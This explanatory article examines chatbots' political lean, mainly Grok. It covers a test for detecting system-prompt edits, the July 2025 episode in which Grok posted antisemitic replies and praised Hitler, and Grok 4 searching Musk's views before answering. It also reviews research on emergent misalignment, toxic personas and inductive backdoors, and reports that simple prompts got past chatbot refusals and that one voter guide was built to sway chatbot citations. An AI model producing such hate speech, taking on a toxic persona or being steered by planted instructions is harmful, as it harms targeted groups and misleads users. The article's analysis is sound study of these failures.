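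A better test would be to ask the question a hundred times each with the old and new prompts, on the same model and with search switched off. If low fertility became the usual answer only with the new prompt, the prompt would be the cause. If it appeared only with search switched on, Grok was probably taking the answer from its search results. Asking about the greatest threat to Japan, or for five threats instead of one, would then show whether xAI had changed Grok's general outlook or just one embarrassing reply.

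### How an outsider can detect an edit

The Times could rerun Grok's old prompts only because xAI had published them. Most developers keep theirs secret, and xAI's own files had gaps. Kröger and Barkett therefore use a method that needs nothing except the chatbot's answers. Levin and colleagues had devised it to find out whether someone was using a copied system prompt. It compares answers from two dates:

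1. Choose a few open questions on a sensitive topic and ask each one several times. Later, ask them all again the same number of times.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings from the earlier date, then those from the later date, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same.
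4. For each question, mix the earlier and later answers together and deal them at random into two new groups of the same size. Calculate the similarity again, and repeat this many times.

The last step is called a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the dates on the answers are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them should make little difference. If the chatbot has changed, the real groups should be less alike than almost any shuffled ones. The test expresses this as a p-value:

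p = number of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower ÷ total number of shuffles

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about free childcare twenty times in June and twenty times in July, and the average answers for the two months have a similarity of 0.93. If only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles of the answers between the months give a similarity that low, p is 0.004. Kröger and Barkett report a change whenever p is below 0.05. Otherwise they report "insufficient evidence", because failing to find a change does not prove there was none.

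The researchers tested the method on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a variant rewritten by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Their five questions covered subjects such as religion in public institutions and how schools should teach history. The method correctly classified all 50 pairs of answer sets, 37 from different prompts and 13 from the same prompt. But all 37 changed pairs involved the same rewritten prompt, which added references to "biblical values" and limited government, so the result shows only that the method reliably detects one heavy-handed edit. It doesn't show how well the method would detect a single ambiguous line like those of July.

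Kröger and Barkett's other experiments are more varied, though the prompts were short and artificial. They gave two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 either a religious identity or sympathy for one of twenty political controversies, most of them conspiracy theories. For the controversies, they told the model to keep its sympathies implicit and asked only general political questions, such as what government should do about inequality. The method still classified at least 98% of these pairs correctly, so it can evidently detect a slant that the chatbot never states. It classified at least 95% of the religious pairs correctly.

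The method's sensitivity is also its main weakness. Kröger and Barkett warn that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Regular monitoring would also produce false alarms, about two or three a year for someone who tested an unchanged chatbot every week at a significance threshold of 0.05. A stricter threshold would reduce these, but the test would then miss more real edits.

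Even a correct alarm shows only that the answers have changed. Cosine similarity doesn't measure political direction, so an edit that made Grok more progressive could produce the same score as one that made it more conservative. The method also doesn't identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that a chatbot's output can change because of system prompt edits, fine-tuning, model compression or new hardware, among other things. Many such changes are unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked two of the providers about theirs, both declined to give details.

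Finding the direction of a change requires a second test, such as comparing the chatbot's answers with the positions of political parties. Kröger and Barkett consider existing tests of this kind too costly to run often, but an auditor could run them only when the cheaper method detects a change. To establish the cause, the auditor would still need both versions of the prompt and access to an unchanged model.

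## Why did Grok praise Hitler, and why did it look up Musk's opinions?

On 8 July 2025 the Grok bot on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Within days, users of the new Grok 4 model noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's posts before giving an opinion. xAI says it never intended either behaviour, and none of the instructions that have come to light called for them. One hypothesis that would explain both is that a model given only a few hints about its character fills in the rest itself.

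### The posts of 8 July

The episode began when a troll account on X under the name Cindy Steinberg called the children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok attached the name to a woman in a screenshot of a video and added, according to CBS News, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". "Every damn time" comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, so the woman probably had nothing to do with the flood. When users asked Grok what it meant, it replied that people with names like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism".

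The replies got worse as more people joined in. Gab's Andrew Torba drew attention to them. A user commenting on his post asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". Another user asked why, and Czopek reports that Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps. Gizmodo's *Round them up Grok praises Hitler* reports that when an account called "Aryan Awakening" asked about "the solution", Grok said it preferred "red pills" to "final solutions" this time, but that Hitler's efficiency "had its appeal".

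The name MechaHitler comes from a character in the video game Wolfenstein. A user had apparently made Grok choose between that name and "Gigajew", in an exchange the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *No, Grok, No*. Mowshowitz points out that Grok could have picked the other name. Grok also volunteered that it was "engineered for maximum based output".

According to xAI's statement, which the website *groks instructies* reproduces in full, the company disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, just over 16 hours after the previous night's faulty update. Staff had noticed bad replies that morning, so the bot kept running for at least three hours after that. Around the time of the shutdown, Grok's replies attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot's account of its own versions is not reliable evidence. Hadas Gold of CNN reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology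 for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the bot returned to X on Saturday, 12 July.

### Which instruction was to blame?

NPR and Czopek both connected the posts with the published permission to make "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed the outdated instructions that its update had appended to the prompt. There were eleven of them, including one that called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". xAI tested the instructions by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes, and singled out three:

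- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

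The timing and content of the instructions both favour xAI's account. The published permission had been in place since 6 July, but the reported praise for Hitler dates from 8 July, when the appended lines were live. The permission covered only claims backed by evidence, whereas the appended lines were instructions to be provocative and entertaining and to match tone.

Restoring the permission did not bring the behaviour back either. The prompt xAI published after the incident still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they rested on "empirical evidence", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Trolls called for MechaHitler's return, but in the replies Engadget quotes, Grok dismissed it as a bug. However, the new prompt also told Grok to avoid engaging with users who seemed to be manipulating it, and xAI had released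 a new model in the meantime, so either change could have kept the behaviour from returning.

One exchange may not fit xAI's explanation. A user asked Grok whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok said yes, named Jewish executives, and said that critics linked them to "progressive ideologies". Mowshowitz places this exchange before the Hitler posts but doesn't say when it happened. If Grok wrote its answer before the update on the night of 7 July, the lines appended in that update cannot have caused it. An X user quoted by Mowshowitz also pointed to a larger edit two days before that update, which had removed warnings about relying on X posts and search results. Without those warnings, Grok may have given more weight to what it found on X.

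xAI's three lines were therefore probably the main trigger, but they may have acted on a bot that was already close to this behaviour. Ablation can't rule that out. If removing a line stops the antisemitic replies, the line was necessary in that prompt, but it might do nothing in another prompt or another model. xAI's statement doesn't say whether the company also tried removing the published permission, which was in force when the trouble started.

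Outsiders can't settle the question, because they have only xAI's word for what the live prompt contained, and the statement gives no results from the ablations. They also can't check xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Mowshowitz, writing before the statement, doubted that the published permission alone could have caused the behaviour and suspected fine-tuning. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had quietly begun using Grok 4 on X and would probably have to retrain it, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

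The best evidence against these suspicions is that the problem seems to have been limited to X. Users could still talk to Grok in its private tab, and Mowshowitz knew of no reports that it had gone wrong there. If both versions ran on the same weights, the cause must be the text the public bot received. But xAI could have been running a different model on X.

### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk

Soon after Grok 4's release, Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. In its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth". It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, found 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel".

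The data scientist Jeremy Howard had documented the behaviour first. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in Howard's test, 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question on the conflict concerned Musk's views. Others saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but according to The Decoder, Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

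Neither Grok's system prompt, which it readily recited, nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. The system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that, rather than following a hidden instruction, the model had combined two facts, that it was "Grok 4 built by xAI" and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred that Musk's views were relevant when someone asked for its own.

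Several details support this. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of Grok's reasoning: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". A secret order to follow Musk would not explain that result well, but a model trying to find out what "Grok" thinks might plausibly search for either Musk's views or its own past statements.

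Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treated the searches as proof of deliberate deception, partly because a security researcher had seen Grok try to conceal them. But xAI let users read the log that showed the searches, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to keep the policy secret.

On 15 July, xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis and gave much the same explanation as Willison for the searches. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". This doesn't establish where the behaviour came from. Grok may have inferred its connection to Musk each time, or its training may have rewarded agreement with him. xAI also promised to fix the underlying model, which suggests it didn't think the problem lay only in the prompt.

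xAI admitted to a related fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the internet, found the meme about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". Willison quotes the correction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to "represent the identity you already know". Grok's earlier behaviour had become part of the material from which it worked out who it was.

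### A persona from a few hints

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose a general theory that would cover both episodes. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting text requires predicting what its writer would say. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, an instruction both adds a rule and gives the model a clue about which character is speaking. The model then infers that character's other traits from what such characters are usually like.

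For Grok 4, the clue would be its name and maker. It had no opinion of its own, so it reported the opinions of the company's owner. On 8 July, the clues would be the instructions to be "maximally based" and unafraid of offending people. Many X accounts that describe themselves this way also repeat memes about Jewish surnames, so a model playing that character might repeat them too, even though no instruction mentioned Jews.

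Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this could escalate:

new odds of a persona = old odds × (probability of the text under that persona ÷ probability of the text under the usual assistant)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% chance of acting as an extremist, and its instructions are ten times as likely to accompany an extremist's writing as an ordinary assistant's. The chance rises to about 9%. If the model then posts a reply that is fifty times as likely to come from an extremist, the chance rises to about 83%. This is how a model's own bad reply can make the next one worse. The explanation also fits Grok's behaviour elsewhere. Mowshowitz notes that Grok was still criticising Donald Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service in other conversations, which would have contained fewer clues pointing to an extremist.

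The experimental support comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their control experiment, which is the important part for the persona hypothesis. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, because the code no longer suggested an assistant who would secretly harm a user.

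Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect beyond code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set at a time and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When the researchers asked a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

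The researchers then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which represented a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad advice. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by the insecure-code training.

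The case most like Grok's is in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), where a model fine-tuned on scattered, individually harmless facts inferred that they all described Hitler and took on his identity. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that weaker cues can also change a model's behaviour. Chatbots fine-tuned to write stories about human characters picked up the characters' traits in ordinary conversations, even when a trait occurred in only 2% of the stories. When two traits conflicted, a chatbot more often adopted the trait of the character who resembled it more. The chatbots continued to identify as AIs.

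These experiments differ from the events of 8 July because the researchers fine-tuned their models, whereas xAI attributed Grok's failure to instructions. Two findings make the experiments more relevant to Grok's case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the broad misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, so the persona was already available in the weights. *Story Imprinting* also used few-shot prompting to give a model a helpful or unhelpful persona, which determined whether the model took its traits from the helpful or the unhelpful characters.

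Neither finding shows that a few lines of instructions like xAI's can activate an extremist persona. Adding a pattern directly to a model's internal activity is a much stronger intervention than telling it to be "based". To test the hypothesis on Grok, xAI would have to run the July model on the same threads with and without the lines it blamed, and check whether a toxic persona became more active before the antisemitic replies appeared.

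### Provocation, imitation and weak safety training

Musk gave a simpler explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". Users did provoke Grok. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into "recommending a second Holocaust", and the question about a historical figure invited an offensive answer. Mowshowitz adds that posts can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show all the text Grok was given. Twitter users had similarly baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016.

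But people bait chatbots all the time, so provocation alone doesn't explain why it worked so well that day. Engadget says that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. The historian Angus Johnston called the claim that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

xAI's own explanation, imitation of the thread, accounts for more. It gives a reason for the sudden change, because the appended lines told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok usually accommodates users to a lesser degree. In a conversation from the dataset *@GrokSet* (2026), a user complains angrily about X's moderation. Grok sympathises and agrees that enforcement is inconsistent, but says this is "not a conspiracy".

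Imitation explains the "Aryan Awakening" exchange well, since the antisemitism was already in the question. It explains the first Steinberg reply less well, because copying the tone of the troll's taunt about dead children would have made Grok cruel but not antisemitic. Unless someone else in the thread had already brought up the surname, Grok introduced it. The persona hypothesis explains this better. The two explanations are compatible, though, since the posts in a thread are also clues about what sort of character is speaking.

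The third possibility is that xAI had not trained Grok well enough to refuse. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots learn from unfiltered online data and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the published permission would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but he cited no test. After the posts, xAI said it had since taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts it, which implies that its earlier safeguards were inadequate.

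Researchers disagree about how much weak safety training could explain. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code causes broad misbehaviour by eroding a model's earlier alignment, so no new persona is needed. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this isn't the complete explanation. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It showed no general misalignment beforehand and became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had little safety training to erode. But when they trained models with rewards instead of example answers, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it.

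Weak safety training would explain why nothing stopped Grok from praising Hitler, but not what prompted it to. It also can't explain by itself why the private version apparently behaved normally, if both versions had the same weights. Musk seemed to think the problem went beyond one bad update. Techdirt reports that when a user complained that the latest Grok still accepted climate science, Musk replied that attempts to make it less left-wing too easily turned it into "mechahitler".

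## Which way do the chatbots sold as anti-woke lean in 2026?

Tests of Grok in 2026 gave conflicting results. In June it gave the Washington Post more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. In October, when researchers pressed it to say whom Americans should vote for, it refused about a quarter of the time and named a Republican in nine out of ten of its other answers. Arya, the chatbot that Gab sells as conservative, scored at the far right of the scale in one comparison and leaned left in another. The testers used different chatbot versions, questions and means of access, so all of these results may be correct.

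### Policy questions

In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models through their APIs (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The questions came from the study in which 10,000 Americans rated older models' answers. In the system prompt, the Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without using the first person. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

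The Decoder lists the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 endorsed a single-payer health system and the abolition of the electoral college, and gave only one purely right-leaning answer.

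Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Because the trans rights answer matched Musk's public position, The Decoder suspects that someone adjusted Grok on that issue. It also suggests that Grok leans left elsewhere because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their output. Both explanations are plausible, but the Post recorded only the models' answers, which don't show what caused them.

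Schaul reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument "12 times more often" than a right-leaning one. It is not clear what this counts, because half of Arya's 30 answers were purely left-leaning, and 15 does not divide evenly by 12. The Post may have included repeated answers in the ratio, or it may have meant 12 more answers, such as 15 against 3, but Arya leans left either way.

The scoring looks fairly reliable. The Post asked each question five times and had an OpenAI model sort the repeated answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance between left and right stayed about the same. Google and OpenAI both said they could not reproduce the results. Google's dispute concerns about two one-sided Gemini answers out of 30, but GPT-5.5 gave about 24, too many to put down to chance.

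Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The 30-word limit probably does make one-sided answers more common, since on a topic like free childcare it leaves space for only one developed argument or two bare ones. But Gemini nearly always included both sides, so the limit doesn't force a model to choose. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus, so a missing conservative argument may simply reflect the evidence. That objection is weak on questions such as how much to tax the wealthy.

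Brookings got almost the opposite result for Arya in late 2025. Using ordinary chat windows, it gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Brookings asked every question three times, insisted on one of the listed options and normally used the most frequent answer. Arya's answers placed it in Pew's "faith and flag conservative" group and made it the most conservative of the seven on both scales of the Political Compass. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them.

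Arya was also erratic. Its three answers to the same question differed 42.5% of the time, and it sometimes scrambled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Using the most frequent answer hides this variation, as Brookings acknowledges, and makes Arya look more consistently conservative than it was.

The system prompt most likely explains why Arya's two results differ. Brookings used Gab's own app, where Gab could tell Arya what to believe through a prompt like the leaked one. The Post used the API and supplied a prompt that didn't mention politics. If Gab's instructions were absent there, Arya's conservatism was a surface change that disappeared without them. But it is not known what text Gab adds to API requests, and Gab did not respond to the Post.

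The choice of topics might also have contributed. The leaked prompt gave Arya no views on taxes or public spending, so it may have shown its default lean when the Post asked about those. But Arya was also the most conservative chatbot on the economic half of the Political Compass, which weakens this explanation. Putting the Post's questions to Arya in Gab's app would help settle this. If its answers on taxes moved right, the difference in access would be the better explanation.

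Grok's results on the same two quizzes were less clear. Brookings found that it had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's earlier test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network, scored on the left in both quizzes.

### News and elections

Grok leaned clearly to the right in a test released in May 2026 by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots. In *Introducing NewsBench*, the company says it put 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and everyday subjects to four chatbots. AI judges graded the answers for accuracy, neutrality and quality of sources. Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. Almost a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check.

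| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Direction on election questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left about 16 times as often as right | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often | All left |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left | 76% right |

The last two columns cover only failed answers, so Grok could fail to the right four times as often as to the left and still answer most questions acceptably. The other three chatbots' one-sided answers nearly all leaned left in both this test and the Post's. Only Grok leaned in different directions in the two tests.

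Forum AI gave each chatbot two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times, ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given, and Claude and Gemini engaged with both without taking a side. A single pair of prompts is weak evidence of how Grok answers in general, but the Post's test lacked this kind of check because it repeated its questions without rewording them.

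In these results, a more slanted chatbot was not necessarily less accurate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 52% of Grok's answers to election questions contained at least one error, compared with nearly 36% across all four chatbots. ChatGPT made the fewest errors, though its failures were the most lopsided overall. Some errors were politically slanted. When Forum AI asked for a comparison of childcare costs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is. Anthropic asked to see the data behind the study, and the other three companies did not comment.

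The most lopsided figures come from Convovo, a research team that worked with Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University. On 21 October 2026 it asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, through their APIs, whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, describes the method from Convovo's published code and data. The question named the race but not the candidates, demanded one name without hedging, and let the model search the web. Convovo asked it three times for each race, which gave 1,437 answers per model:

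| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |

When they named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, so the headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result. Grok named a Republican in about two-thirds of all its answers. The two models still differed sharply, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that they agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

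A model could favor the same party in nearly every race without being strongly partisan, however. The two parties differ in much the same ways from one race to the next, so a model with only a mild preference for lower taxes might pick the Republican almost every time. By asking about 479 races, Convovo came closer to repeating one question than to measuring a model's politics 479 separate times.

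Convovo also recorded which sources the models used. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used reference sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

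Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat. Grok more often compared the two candidates, and it was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was caught up in a major controversy.

The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI told reporters that the API test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, and that it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. This does limit what the test shows, because most voters use the app. But Parikh said that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals, and that the recommendations then resembled those from the API. If so, the refusals hide the models' preferences without removing them.

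### Why the results for Grok conflict

| Test | Access | Form of answer | Web search | Grok's lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, late 2025 | App | One option from a list | Not stated | Left on one quiz, further right than in Rozado's test on the other |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Not stated | Free | Answers cited web sources | Right |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | API | Free, up to 30 words | Not stated | Left |
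| Convovo, October 2026 | API | One name | On | Right |

Grok leaned right in both of the tests in which it clearly used the web, so its searches may be responsible. Convovo tested this by switching search off and listing the candidates' names and parties in the question. 林 reports that Grok then refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Begeek describes a smaller trial of 30 races, in which GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and refused five times. Grok chose the Democrat three times and refused 27 times.

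Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is largely determined by its weights, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The evidence for GPT is good, because it kept choosing Democrats with search off. The evidence for Grok is weaker, because Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties at the same time. Grok may have refused because it could not search, or because the party labels made it more obvious that choosing meant taking sides. Listing the candidates with search on would show which change mattered. Convovo also asked the original question with search off, but a model may then lack information about who is standing.

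A refusal also doesn't show which way a model leans. Grok's three choices of a Democrat hint that it leans left without web access, which would fit the Post's result, but a model choosing between the two parties at random would pick three Democrats one time in eight. Antipov likewise notes that 30 races are too few to establish the cause.

Even if search results determine Grok's answers, the lean may come from its training or instructions, since Grok generated its own search terms and either could have shaped them. A model that searches for crime and immigration will probably find more reasons to vote Republican than one that searches for abortion. Conservative sources also do not guarantee conservative answers. Truth Search used conservative outlets but still scored on the left in the Brookings test, perhaps because many of the articles were off-topic.

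A chatbot's lean on election questions could also shift within weeks while its weights and prompt stay the same, because search results can change without any action by the developer. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first tended to cite established non-profit guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief by the Post's second round of tests.

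Hidden instructions are another possible cause. Convovo added no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens, roughly 900 words, which the researchers could not read or remove. Parikh thinks they may be instructions. They might tell Grok how to handle politics, or they might only explain how to use the search tool. A first step would be to check whether the token count falls when search is off. In a 2025 New York Times test, Grok gave more neutral answers without xAI's editorial instructions, so it is credible that hidden instructions affect its political answers, but nobody has shown that these tokens do.

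The difference between API and app cannot fully explain the conflict, because the Post and Convovo both used APIs and got opposite results for Grok. It may still matter within each test. The Post added its own system prompt, while Convovo added none. It is unclear whether the Post's requests to Grok included the same extra text.

The form of the answer does not fully explain the differences in results either. Grok leaned right when it could answer Forum AI freely, and left when Brookings made it choose from Pew's options. But format can have a large effect. Vetto, a company with its own neutrality benchmark, tested the same versions that the Post used, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 54 conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. A panel of four models judged the outcomes. Grok passed 72% of the time, the best result of five models, while Gemini, by far the most balanced model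 in the Post's test, came last with 30%. Giving both sides in one short answer is evidently a different skill from staying neutral through a long conversation with a user who pushes for a side. The two tests also differed in their topics and judges, though, so the length of the conversation may not be the only reason.

Changes between versions of Grok could account for some of the disagreement. Brookings copied Rozado's wording and still got answers further to the right than Rozado had received nearly two years earlier. The Post then tested Grok 4.3 and Convovo tested Grok 4.7, four months apart, and Grok's developer may have retrained it in between. An anecdote from the conservative site PJ Media (2025) also suggests a change. The site complained on election day in November 2025 that Grok, given sample ballots, had recommended Democrats and a yes vote on California's Proposition 50, a plan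 to redraw congressional districts. But the ballots listed candidates and Convovo's main test did not, so the newer version might respond to ballots in the same way. Running the Post's questions on Grok 4.7, or Convovo's on Grok 4.3, would test directly whether the version matters.

The mix of issues matters because Grok does not take the same side on everything. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gives 12 purely left-leaning answers and eight purely right-leaning ones to a list of 30 questions. Adding five questions on trans rights, all with right-leaning answers, would put the right ahead by 13 to 12 without any change in the model. A single average can also hide movement in both directions. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) found this pattern in the encyclopedia that Grok writes. Convovo's question is especially sensitive to the mix of issues because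 choosing a candidate means weighing dozens of them against each other. If Grok gives crime more weight than health care, it can recommend a Republican even when it agrees with the Democrat on most of the Post's questions.

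## How far does a system prompt alone move a model's politics?

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a system prompt by asking the same model the same questions and changing only the accompanying text. Tests of finished chatbots can't separate that effect from those of the weights, web search or a change of version. The experiments show that naming a political side can greatly shift large models' answers to a questionnaire. Small models respond less predictably, and there is much less evidence about instructions like xAI's, which named no side.

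### Seven strengths of one instruction

If a prompt controls a model's politics, a stronger prompt should have a stronger effect. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 12B in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They added one of six sentences to the model's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" through "You lean conservative" and "You lean liberal" to "You strongly support liberal views". A seventh condition added no sentence.

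The model's task was to improve people's Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and it did not have to give opinions. The rest of the system prompt told it to keep the user's voice and meaning.

The researchers gave each post an opinion score from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers that compare a text with posts people had already labelled. They then calculated:

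bias = opinion score of the rewritten post − opinion score of the original

One of the paper's examples comes from another model, Llama 3.1 8B, without any political prefix. A user's post, tagged "#feminist", said that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly. It scored 0.704. The model's version, "proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", scored 0.965, so the bias was 0.965 − 0.704 = 0.261 in favour of feminism. A positive bias favours the topic, so it is left-leaning for feminism but right-leaning for Trump.

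Without a prefix, Gemma's average bias was positive on every topic except atheism. As the prefixes went from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, the bias in favour of Clinton rose and the bias in favour of Trump fell. The bias in favour of abortion weakened as the prefix became more conservative, and eventually reversed. The effect of a prefix is the difference between the bias with it and the bias without it. To take invented numbers, if the average bias on abortion is +0.10 without a prefix and −0.04 with the most conservative one, the prefix has shifted the bias by 0.14, although the rewritten posts are only slightly more anti-abortion than the originals.

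This test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers ran it on one model, mainly to check their scoring method. They also excluded rewrites that reversed the original post's position, because a user would be unlikely to post them. Such reversals were common on some topics. Even without a prefix, Gemma turned about 61% of the anti-feminist posts into pro-feminist ones.

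### Personas with and without a label

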